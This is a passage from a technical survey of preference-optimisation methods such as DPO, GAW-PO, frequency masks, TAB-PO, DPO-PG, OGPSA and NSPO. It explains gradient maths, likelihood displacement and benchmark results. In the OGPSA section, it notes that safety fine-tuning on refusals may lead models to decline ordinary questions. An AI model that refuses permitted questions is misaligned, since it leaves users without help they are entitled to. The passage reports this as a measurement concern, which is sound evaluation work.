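| AAO | 40.5 |
| SimPO | 40.6 |
| IPO | 40.7 |
| TI-DPO | 40.9 |
| DPO | 41.0 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.3 |
| GAW-PO | 42.0 |

GAW-PO's lead over DPO is weak evidence that token weights help, because the two methods used different learning rates (10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO). The lead also varied by benchmark. GAW-PO was 4.4 points ahead on BBH and 3.4 ahead on the coding test LiveCodeBench, but 3.5 behind on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

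A second experiment used the higher learning rate for both methods and varied β from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached its best average, 47.8, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's best result.

The most useful comparison replaces GAW-PO's weights at β = 0.002 with simpler weights of about the same average size. The starting model scored 68.8 on HumanEval+, another coding test.

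| Weights on rejected tokens | Average score | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

The uniform version is a pure side-weight method with a ratio of about 2, and it avoids most of DPO's collapse. Choosing the weights by token adds another 2.1 points, or about 1.0 point if HumanEval+ is excluded. These controls suggest that both the choice of tokens and the overall reduction in the penalty matter.

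Dutulescu and colleagues also tried replacing the dataset average with several cluster averages. They clustered the chosen gradients by direction and protected a rejected token if it matched its own pair or any cluster's average. Four clusters scored 47.94, eight scored 47.89 and two scored 46.60, compared with 47.82 for the original method. The 0.12 gain from four clusters is smaller than the uncertainty implied by the variation between runs. Nearly all the loss with two clusters came from HumanEval+, where the score dropped to 63.0. Such a large drop on one test after a small change in method may reflect something specific to that test, such as the answer format.

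### Masks from training and from word counts

A mask is a set of token weights that are mostly or entirely 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues outlined *sparse preference optimisation* in 2024 as a possible remedy for gradient entanglement. Their design learns the mask during training, with a penalty that pushes most of its entries to zero. Each gradient step should then come mainly from the few tokens that distinguish the responses. SparsePO, a separate method that Christopoulou and colleagues published the same month, also learns sparse masks.

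*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned mask with one based on token frequency. The method counts how often each token type occurs in 4,000 training pairs and gives zero weight to every type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3, this masks 50 types, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks. The masked tokens stay in the model's input, but their log-probabilities no longer enter the margin. Both responses use the same mask, so shared openings still cancel.

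The reasoning is that a few common token types account for much of what two responses share. In Anthropic-HH, 69 types made up 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. Saini and colleagues also computed gradients with and without the masked tokens at several checkpoints of a DPO run. The mask lowered the average cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at every checkpoint. A lower cosine makes likelihood displacement less likely if the ratio of the two gradient norms stays the same, but the mask can also change that ratio.

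They then trained two instruction-tuned models for one epoch on UltraFeedback prompts paired with the models' own responses. TGDPO, one of the baselines, guides its token weights with a token-level reward. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent, with reported uncertainties of about 0.5 to 0.8 points.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B |
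|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.7 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 34.9 |
| SimPO | 47.8 | 48.5 | 51.6 | 32.8 |
| SparsePO | 51.1 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| TGDPO | 51.4 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Frequent-token mask | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 36.5 |

The mask performed best in every comparison, though only slightly better than the best alternative. It also changes the pair weight, because the input to the logistic function now includes only the margin of the remaining tokens. If this margin grows more slowly than the full one, the pair keeps its influence for longer, as it would with a smaller β. DPO did best at β = 0.01, the smallest value that Saini and colleagues tried, so an even smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

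The number of masked types made a surprisingly large difference on Llama 3 8B:

| Masked types | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 | 48.2% |
| About 50 | 53.1% |
| About 100 | 42.7% |

Masking the 25 most common token types did worse than DPO, and masking 100 did much worse. If common tokens simply interfered with learning, masking 25 should have helped a little. The benefit of masking therefore depends on a narrow choice of threshold, which may not carry over to other data.

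The random control is also less informative than GAW-PO's. Masking 50 random token types gave 50.2%, close to DPO. But Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 types, most of them rare, so a random 50 would usually cover very little text. The 50 most frequent types covered 36% of the tokens in held-out UltraFeedback responses. A fairer control would mask a random 36% of token positions.

### Extra weight for uncertain chosen tokens

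Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, worked on information extraction, where a model reads a text and writes a structured record of what it contains. A correct record and an incorrect one can be identical except for one label, so most of their tokens are shared brackets, field names and punctuation. The researchers keep the ordinary DPO loss and add a term that restores the probability of uncertain chosen tokens:

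L = −log σ(βm) + (λ/n) Σ_t −log p_t

Here p_t is the policy's probability for a chosen token. The sum covers only the n chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold τ, and the term is zero if there are none. The main settings were τ = 0.87, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5.

In the gradient, each uncertain chosen token has weight βσ(−βm) + λ/n, and every other token has DPO's weight, βσ(−βm). With ten uncertain tokens, these weights are 0.30 and 0.25 at the start of training, and about 0.053 and 0.003 at a margin of 10. The restoring term is therefore a small correction at first, but if the same tokens stay uncertain, it dominates once the pair is well separated. From then on, training mostly resembles supervised fine-tuning on those tokens.

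Fodeh and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks. PV-Miner requires labelling passages in messages between patients and clinicians, and SciERC requires extracting entities and the relations between them from scientific text. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct items found, on a scale from 0 to 100. SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning.

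| Model | PV-Miner detailed labels: SFT | DPO | TAB-PO | SciERC relations: SFT | DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 65.4 | 74.0 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 75.8 | 80.6 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.1 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 58.7 |

TAB-PO beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons across both tasks and all their measures. As the theory predicts, the gains were largest for labels and links, which depend on a few decisive tokens, and smaller for finding the right passage.

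It is less clear that selecting uncertain tokens matters. On Llama 3.2 3B, raising τ from 0.87 to 0.95 lowered the F1 for PV-Miner's main labels only from 80.5 to 80.3. Tokens between these thresholds are already likely and have small gradients, so including them makes little difference. An ordinary likelihood term on every chosen token might therefore work about as well, but none of the six baselines has such a constant term.

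Lowering τ to 0.25 reduced the score to 61.6, well below DPO's 74.8, although DPO has no restoring term. One possible explanation is that, when a record has only one uncertain token, the averaging gives that token all of λ and a starting weight of 0.75, three times that of its neighbours.

### Cost and the risk of a wrong weight

Counting tokens takes almost no compute, and TAB-PO reuses probabilities that the DPO loss already needs. Computing GAW-PO's weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, even though a single pass gives the inner products of all of a response's tokens with one direction. Developers who train repeatedly on the same pairs can reuse the weights, so the extra compute matters most to those who train only once.

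The main danger of token weights is that they may remove the token on which the preference depends. Saini and colleagues used the reward model PairRM to test how much frequent tokens matter on average. On complete responses from Anthropic-HH, PairRM agreed with the human label 67.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 61.4% without the frequent tokens and to 56.7% when the same number of tokens was deleted at random. With only the frequent tokens left, it was 51.7%, close to chance. Frequent tokens therefore give a reward model little information on average, but the preference in a particular pair could still depend on one.

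Saini and colleagues list the digits 1, 2 and 3 among the frequent types for the Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 tokenisers. With those lists, the mask would remove the only informative token from the pair about the shop. The opening cancels as before, so only the interference from "today" remains. In the three-parameter example, the step becomes C(0, −2, 0), which makes both answers less likely and leaves the digits unchanged. The same problem could affect arithmetic, dates and doses.

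GAW-PO's weights depend on context, which reduces this risk. In a rejected answer about the chemistry of oxides, the word "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. A wrong weight also does less damage, since every rejected token keeps at least 27% of its penalty. But the weights come from the starting model and stay fixed while the policy's gradients change. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) instead adds a token-level penalty on the rejected response that grows during training, after the policy has learned the broad preference.

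TAB-PO never removes a token, so it has the opposite weakness. Annotation errors in the chosen response are often tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and the restoring term gives such tokens extra weight.

To first order, a DPO step on a pair never narrows that pair's margin. Token weights also weaken this guarantee. When the loss contains fixed token weights, as in GAW-PO and frequent-token masking, the guarantee covers only the weighted margin, so the unweighted margin can shrink.

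### Different factors for different layers

A language model consists of a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. The full gradient is one long vector made up of each layer's part, g = (g_1, g_2, …). Multiplying each part by its own positive factor a_k preserves the direction within every layer but changes the direction of the full vector unless the factors are equal. Suppose two layers have gradients of length 3 and 4. If a developer halves the second, the cosine between the old and new updates is

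(3 · 3 + 4 · 2) / (√(3² + 4²) · √(3² + 2²)) = 17/18.0 ≈ 0.94

so the update turns by about 19°. Its length also falls, from 5 to 3.6.

To first order, the chosen log-probability changes by

C Σ_k a_k(‖s_w,k‖² − ⟨s_w,k, s_l,k⟩)

where s_w,k and s_l,k are the parts of s_w and s_l in layer k. Layer factors can therefore prevent likelihood displacement if the two gradients conflict in some layers but not in others. For example, if one layer contributes +2 and another −3, the chosen response becomes less likely. Halving the second layer's factor changes the total from −1 to +0.5. If every layer's contribution is negative, no positive factors will help. Unlike token weights, layer factors cannot narrow the margin to first order, because the margin changes by C Σ_k a_k‖s_w,k − s_l,k‖².

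Multiplying a layer's gradient by a constant has almost no effect under Adam, because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient. A developer who uses Adam has to scale the final update instead, by setting a separate learning rate for each layer.

*Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* (ICML 2026) argues that layers respond to different aspects of a preference pair. It reports, from an analysis of gradients, that the semantic complexity of the prompt mainly drives updates in the lower layers, while uncertainty about which response is better mainly affects the upper layers. Its method, GDO-DPO, is a curriculum that paces learning separately for complexity and uncertainty, according to how stable the gradients are in the corresponding layers. The paper reports a gain of 4.1% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with particularly strong results on reasoning tasks. An earlier proposal, *Hierarchical Alignment*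 (2025), applies DPO to separate blocks of layers, which it associates with syntax, logic and factual accuracy.

Even if a type of pair tends to produce large gradients in certain layers, those layers may not be the best ones to change. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 does not prove that they are, because a curriculum can also change the influence of each pair and the total size of the steps. An experiment could isolate the effect of layer factors by comparing them with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, in the same order and with steps of the same length. In the two-layer example under plain gradient descent, this means a comparison with DPO at a learning rate reduced by 28%.

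## Projecting the update away from unwanted directions

Side weights, token weights and layer factors make parts of an update larger or smaller. *Projection* removes one part completely. If g is a gradient and u is a direction that a developer wants to keep out of the update, the projected gradient is

g − (⟨g, u⟩/‖u‖²)u

The subtracted term is the component of g along u, and the remainder is perpendicular to u. To first order, a small step along the remainder does not change any quantity whose gradient is u. To remove several directions, a developer finds perpendicular unit vectors u_1, u_2, … that span the same subspace as those directions, then subtracts the component of g along each vector.

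The result is never longer than g. Its length is √(1 − γ²)‖g‖, where γ is the cosine of the angle between g and the removed subspace.

In preference optimisation, the unwanted direction u can be the gradient of the pair's own rejected response, or it can come from tasks unrelated to the pair.

### Removing the conflict inside a pair

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, introduced a method of the former kind, DPO-PG (for "projected gradient"). For a single pair, its plain gradient step is

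Δθ = η(s_w − a s_l), where a = max(0, ⟨s_w, s_l⟩)/‖s_l‖²

The method starts with s_w, as in supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and subtracts its component along s_l. If the inner product of s_w and s_l is zero or negative, then a = 0 and nothing is subtracted, because a step along s_w does not make the rejected response more likely.

In the running example, with norms of 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.6, a is 1.6/4 = 0.4. Per unit of learning rate, the changes are

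chosen: 1 − 0.4 · 1.6 = 0.36

rejected: 1.6 − 0.4 · 4 = 0

Side weights of 1 and 0.4 would produce the same step as the projection. Their ratio is 2.5, the upper limit of the disentanglement band. Within any pair with a positive cosine, projection is equivalent to reweighting at the band's upper limit, because the ratio 1/a equals ‖s_l‖/(ρ‖s_w‖), the formula for that limit. The resulting step gives the chosen response the largest first-order gain of any step of the same length that does not make the rejected response more likely. It leaves no margin, since any higher ratio would make the rejected response more likely.

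When the cosine ρ is positive, the chosen response's log-probability rises by η‖s_w‖²(1 − ρ²), which is positive unless the two gradients are parallel. At a cosine of 0.99, this is 2% of the gain from supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response at the same learning rate. Like the other side-weight methods, DPO-PG has little effect on pairs with nearly identical gradients.

The formula contains no β, logistic weight or reference model. DPO-PG therefore has no hyperparameters of its own to tune, but it does not down-weight pairs that the policy already separates well or limit how far the policy drifts.

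### What the guarantee covers in practice

In training, Won and colleagues average the chosen gradients and the rejected gradients over a batch of 64 pairs before projecting. The guarantee then applies to the two averages, so the chosen response in a particular pair can still become less likely.

They also prove that a small step lowers the DPO loss. The proof works for one pair but does not extend to every batch. Suppose a step widens one pair's margin by 3 and narrows another's by 1, so the average margin grows. If the pairs have logistic weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the DPO loss still rises, because it changes in proportion to −(0.1 · 3 − 0.5 · 1) = +0.2.

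The optimiser can weaken the guarantee too. The experiments used RMSprop, which, like Adam, divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its size. Suppose the rejected gradient is (2, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −2), perpendicular to it. If the running averages match the sizes of the current entries, RMSprop turns the step into (1, −1). The inner product of this step with the rejected gradient is 2 − 1 = 1, so the rejected response becomes more likely.

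These problems did not show up in the average curves. Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B for five epochs on each of two Magpie datasets, whose responses come from language models. In all four combinations, DPO-PG raised the average chosen log-probability and kept the average rejected log-probability steady or lowered it, while DPO lowered the chosen log-probability.

### DPO-PG against DPOP, Cal-DPO and DPO

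Won and colleagues designed DPO-PG after two existing remedies for likelihood displacement gave unsatisfactory results. On Magpie data, DPOP widened the margin less effectively than DPO, and Cal-DPO, another DPO variant, did not reliably stop the chosen log-probability from falling. They report that extensive tuning solved neither problem. This comparison rests on training curves, so it supports DPO-PG as a way to control likelihoods but does not show that DPO-PG produces better answers than the other two methods.

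The answers were mostly worse than DPO's. The table gives win rates (%) on Arena-Hard and Elo ratings, which measure relative strength, on WildBench. Both benchmarks test open-ended answers. The ranges for DPO cover four values of β.

| Model and data | Arena-Hard: DPO | DPO-PG | WildBench: DPO | DPO-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Pro | 18.5–23.4 | 19.6 | 1142–1147 | 1130 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-G27 | 25.4–30.0 | 24.0 | 1137–1149 | 1130 |
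| Gemma 2 9B, Magpie-Pro | 33.8–36.7 | 24.9 | 1167–1174 | 1152 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Magpie-G27 | 32.1–40.8 | 31.2 | 1169–1177 | 1152 |

The gap is clearest for Gemma 2 on Magpie-Pro. Several of the other gaps are within the reported uncertainty, which is about 2 points on Arena-Hard and 10 to 18 on WildBench. DPO-PG also had a higher average reciprocal rank than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, but this measure does not show how large the differences were.

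Won and colleagues conclude that a policy must spread its probability more widely to follow general instructions, which lowers the likelihood of the chosen responses, while a more concentrated policy does better on factual questions. But DPO-PG also drops the logistic weight and the reference model, and it barely lowers the likelihood of the rejected responses. Any of these differences could explain its weaker open-ended answers. Preventing likelihood displacement did not by itself improve those answers, so a fall in the chosen log-probability does not always need correcting.

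### Protecting abilities outside the pair

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to do everything else. This safety training can make the model worse at unrelated tasks, a loss known as the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to reduce the loss by projection. Their method, OGPSA, works with the ordinary gradient of supervised fine-tuning or of DPO, and proceeds as follows:

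1. The program takes small batches from two reference sets, with 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For DPO, these are also preference pairs, such as a correct answer and a hallucinated one.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss on each batch.
3. It turns the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, and drops one if the two are nearly parallel.
4. It removes both components from the gradient of the safety loss and updates the model with the remainder.
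5. It repeats steps 1 to 3 every 5 training steps under DPO, or every 30 under supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−3, 4, 12). The reference gradients span the same plane as the perpendicular unit vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing the safety gradient's components along these two vectors leaves (0, 0, 12), which reduces its length from 13 to 12.

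The inner product of the safety gradient with the first reference gradient is −3, so a descent step would have raised the first reference loss. The inner product with the second is +1, so the same step would have lowered the second reference loss. Projection prevents both changes. OGPSA removes the shared component whether it is harmful or helpful, whereas the max(0, ·) in DPO-PG's formula avoids removing helpful components.

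Among directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected gradient lowers the safety loss fastest. For DPO, a small step therefore still never raises the batch's loss. However, the chosen responses may not become more likely, because OGPSA does not remove any conflict between s_w and s_l.

### Results for OGPSA

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. GPT-4o mini wrote the chosen responses, which were refusals, and the rejected responses were the most unsafe answers in the dataset. The table shows the results for DPO. "Merged" is the average of the original and DPO models' weights. Higher scores are better.

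| Benchmark | Llama: original | DPO | Merged | OGPSA | Qwen: original | DPO | Merged | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmful prompts) | 88.5 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (toxic prompts) | 15.8 | 42.8 | 30.8 | 38.4 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 26.2 | 49.4 |
| StrongReject (jailbreaks) | 56.6 | 97.7 | 73.2 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 72.6 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 1.90 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 1.57 | 2.59 | 3.35 |
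| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.4 |

On Llama, DPO lowered the IFEval score by 26 points. OGPSA avoided most of that loss but scored 12 points lower on StrongReject. On Qwen, DPO did little damage, and the main benefit of OGPSA was better safety. The safety tests mostly count refusals of harmful requests. Sun and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, so a model that refuses too many harmless questions would not lose points on XSTest.

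The headline result comes from supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, where OGPSA raised the "average gain" over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. The separate scores are a much better guide than this average, which gives every benchmark's relative change equal weight and so depends heavily on SimpleQA, where the original scores are tiny. On Qwen, a rise from 0.53 to 3.03 on SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole difference of 13.2, so the other nine benchmarks together got slightly worse.

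OGPSA computes extra gradients but needs little data. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without it, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with the usual remedy of mixing in 10,000 general examples. For DPO on Qwen, this mixing also left the StrongReject score at 46.9, barely above the original model's.

### How far the protection reaches

The preservation argument holds for small steps but becomes less accurate as the model moves. Suppose a reference loss is (a² + b²)/2 and the model starts at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (1, 0). A step of length 0.1 perpendicular to that gradient leads to (1, 0.1) and raises the loss by only 0.005. Ten steps in that same direction lead to (1, 1) and double the loss to 1. If the program recomputes the gradient before every step and moves perpendicular to it, ten steps raise the loss only to 0.55.

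Sun and colleagues tested the effect of an ageing subspace for DPO on Qwen, in a run of about 78 steps.

| Reference gradients | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.57 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Never refreshed | 65.1 | 1.50 | 74.9 | 60.8 |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.91 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.35 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
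| Refreshed every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.49 | 72.4 | 59.9 |

Without refreshing, the protection of SimpleQA disappeared even in this short run. The MMLU and IFEval results fit the theory less well. The large rise in StrongReject is even more surprising, because a projected gradient should reduce the safety loss more slowly than the full gradient, at least to first order and under plain gradient descent. Some of the benefit must come from something outside the preservation argument, such as better generalisation from the training pairs to jailbreaks.

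The evidence is mixed on whether protection is also limited to the kinds of task in the reference set. In one ablation on Qwen, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.94 with only the helpfulness gradient, 3.17 with only the truthfulness gradient and 3.35 with both. But in another, Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems during supervised fine-tuning, and SimpleQA still rose from 0.79 to 3.44, although mathematics problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. The safety data consist of refusals, so the fine-tuned model may have started to decline ordinary questions, and any reference set of real answers might have counteracted this. If so, the method partly protects a general tendency to answer questions, which is useful but different from protecting knowledge.

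### A null space from layer representations

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the computations inside each layer instead. Their method, NSPO, is a reinforcement learning method that uses no preference pairs during training. It builds on GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the model writes several responses to a prompt. A safety classifier scores the responses, and the update raises the log-probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers it for the rest.

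A weight matrix W inside a layer turns an input vector k into the output Wk. Before training, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematical and coding tasks through the original model and collect the input vectors at each matrix as the columns of K. A change Δ to the weights leaves all the corresponding outputs as they were if ΔK = 0, since

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

NSPO multiplies the gradient of each weight matrix by a projection that keeps only the input directions that general tasks do not use (the *null space*). Suppose every general input is a multiple of (1, 0) and one row of a gradient is (2, 3). The projected row is (0, 3). A step along it does not change the output for general inputs, but it changes the output for a safety-related input of (0.6, 0.8) by 2.4 per unit of step size, compared with 3.6 without projection.

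In principle, this is a stronger guarantee than OGPSA's. If ΔK were exactly zero at every weight matrix and the model's other parameters stayed fixed, the model would process the sampled text exactly as before, after any number of steps of any size, so the null space would not become outdated.

In practice, the null space is only approximate. A thousand examples contain far more tokens than an input vector has entries, so the general tasks probably use every direction at least slightly. Niu and colleagues therefore count a direction as part of the null space if its measured use, an eigenvalue of KKᵀ, is below 0.0005. The small errors that remain can grow from layer to layer, which makes the null space computed from the original model out of date. Adam can also move the update out of the null space. Even an exact guarantee would apply only to the sampled text, not to other general tasks.

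### Results for NSPO

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, with rewards from the classifier Llama Guard 4. In the table, the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentages of harmful prompts that led to harmful answers, so lower is better. The GSM8K score is accuracy on maths problems. W-DOOR combines fine-tuning on safe answers with a penalty on harmful ones, and BFPO learns from labels for both helpfulness and safety.

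| Method | Llama: HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | Qwen: HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7 | 14.8 | 62.6 | 18.3 | 40.9 | 80.7 |
| W-DOOR | 2.8 | 30.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 |
| BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 78.3 | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 |
| NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 |

NSPO combined strong safety with almost unchanged mathematics scores. Its largest drop in ability was on AlpacaEval, where Llama's win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The comparison with DPO is weak evidence about the effect of projection, because NSPO also trains on responses newly sampled from the model and uses a different safety signal.

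Comparisons with GRPO itself are more useful, and Niu and colleagues plot them for both models. GRPO made the models safe but damaged their general abilities when run without its usual KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but gave up much of the safety gain. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with projection, did well on both safety and general abilities. The strength of the penalty matters a great deal, but the paper gives its coefficient as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. Running GRPO with different coefficients would show whether NSPO offers a better trade-off than a well-tuned penalty.

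### Shorter steps as an alternative explanation

Projection shortens the gradient, and a smaller update would also preserve more of the original model. How much this matters depends on the cosine γ between the gradient and the removed subspace.

| Cosine γ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining length | 99.5% | 95% | 87% | 60% | 31% |

OGPSA removes at most two directions from a space with billions of dimensions, so it shortens the gradient noticeably only if the safety gradient has a large component along them. NSPO removes many directions in every layer and could shorten the gradient much more. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the null space shrank, general abilities improved and safety declined. Either tighter protection of general abilities or smaller steps could explain these changes in ability and safety.

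DPO-PG is harder to classify. In the running example, projection shortens s_w from 1 to 0.6. DPO multiplies s_w − s_l by βσ(−βm), which is 0.05 at the start of training with β = 0.1, so its gradient has length 0.07. The DPO-PG gradient is therefore about nine times as long. RMSprop removes much of this difference, and we can infer little from equal learning rates about how far each method moved the model.

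NSPO and GRPO were trained with the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, but the lengths of their updates were not matched. NSPO trained for 0.4 epochs and GRPO for one. Niu and colleagues report that using all the data instead of 40% made almost no difference to NSPO, so the shorter training is less likely to explain its better scores. Their plots appear to show that NSPO moved the parameters further than GRPO did, but they were made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and does not reliably preserve distances.

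The merged model in the OGPSA experiments comes closest to a test with matched update sizes. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models halves the total weight change and keeps its direction. On Llama, the merged DPO model and the OGPSA model scored about the same on IFEval (63.4 and 63.8), but OGPSA scored higher on StrongReject (85.9 against 73.2). The merged model was better at refusing requests that involve stereotypes (88.9 against 75.9). Still, a smaller change in the same direction cannot easily explain OGPSA's combination of scores, which suggests that direction has a real effect, though this evidence comes from a single merging ratio.

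## How the content of the pairs sets the direction

A training step on a preference pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair. A gradient's *semantic content* is which other outputs a small step makes more or less likely, and by how much relative to one another. To first order, the change in an output's log-probability is proportional to the inner product of the gradient of that log-probability with s_w − s_l.

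A pair weight multiplies all these changes by the same positive number, so their signs and order stay the same. For a given model, the choice of the two responses therefore determines the semantic content of the pair's DPO gradient, regardless of the pair weight. Researchers can measure this content by comparing output probabilities before and after a step, without analysing the change in the model's parameters.

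The DPO loss does not control these side effects. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can scale down the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor, and distribute the remaining probability arbitrarily among other responses, without changing the loss. For example, if the chosen response falls from probability 0.10 to 0.01 and the rejected one from 0.02 to 0.002, the chosen response is still five times as likely, so the loss is the same. But 0.108 of probability has moved to other responses, and it could go to a paraphrase of the chosen response or to its opposite.

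### Similar answers and opposite outcomes

Razin and colleagues showed in October 2024 that probability can shift to the opposite answer. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, each containing a statement that the model accepts or rejects with a single token. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the chosen tokens, then applied DPO to one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

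| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Similar tokens that gained | Other notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" | |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" | |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
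| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so a shift towards them is harmless. The largest fall in the table, for "Yes" on Llama 3 8B, is of this kind, so the size of a fall is a poor indicator of harm. The harmful shifts came from pairs with similar meanings.

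Many of the chosen tokens started close to a probability of 1 and could hardly rise, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the falls. Razin and colleagues found similar behaviour in base models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

Their explanation starts with the model's last step. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, the *hidden state*, and gives each token z the score ⟨W_z, h⟩, where W_z is a vector that belongs to that token. If training can move h freely, a DPO step moves it by C(W_w − W_l), which changes the score of every token z by

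C⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

The tokens that gain most have vectors that align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. When those two vectors are similar, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, and the remainder can have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

Suppose the first coordinate of a token's vector represents agreement, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and the more emphatic "Never" at (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1), which points towards agreement. With C = 0.1, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" has these effects:

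| Token | Score change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Never | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Yes | +0.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The margin widens as intended, and the model becomes more likely to agree.

This example keeps the token vectors fixed. If training changes them too, the step adds C‖h‖² to the score of "No" and subtracts the same amount from the score of "Never", which works against displacement. Yuan and colleagues' last-layer model includes only this change to the token vectors, so it predicts that the probability of a single chosen token will rise. Their GPT-2 experiment matched this prediction, but in Razin and colleagues' larger models, changes in the hidden state could outweigh this effect.

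### The CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden state at every position. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) of a pair as

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A high score means that the rejected response's summed hidden states have a large component in the direction of the chosen response's. If H_w = (2, 1), a rejected response with H_l = (3, 0) scores 6 − 5 = 1, and one with H_l = (1, 0) scores 2 − 5 = −3. The formula has the same structure as the inner-product condition for displacement, ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ > ‖s_w‖², but uses hidden states instead of gradients, so scoring a dataset takes only one forward pass.

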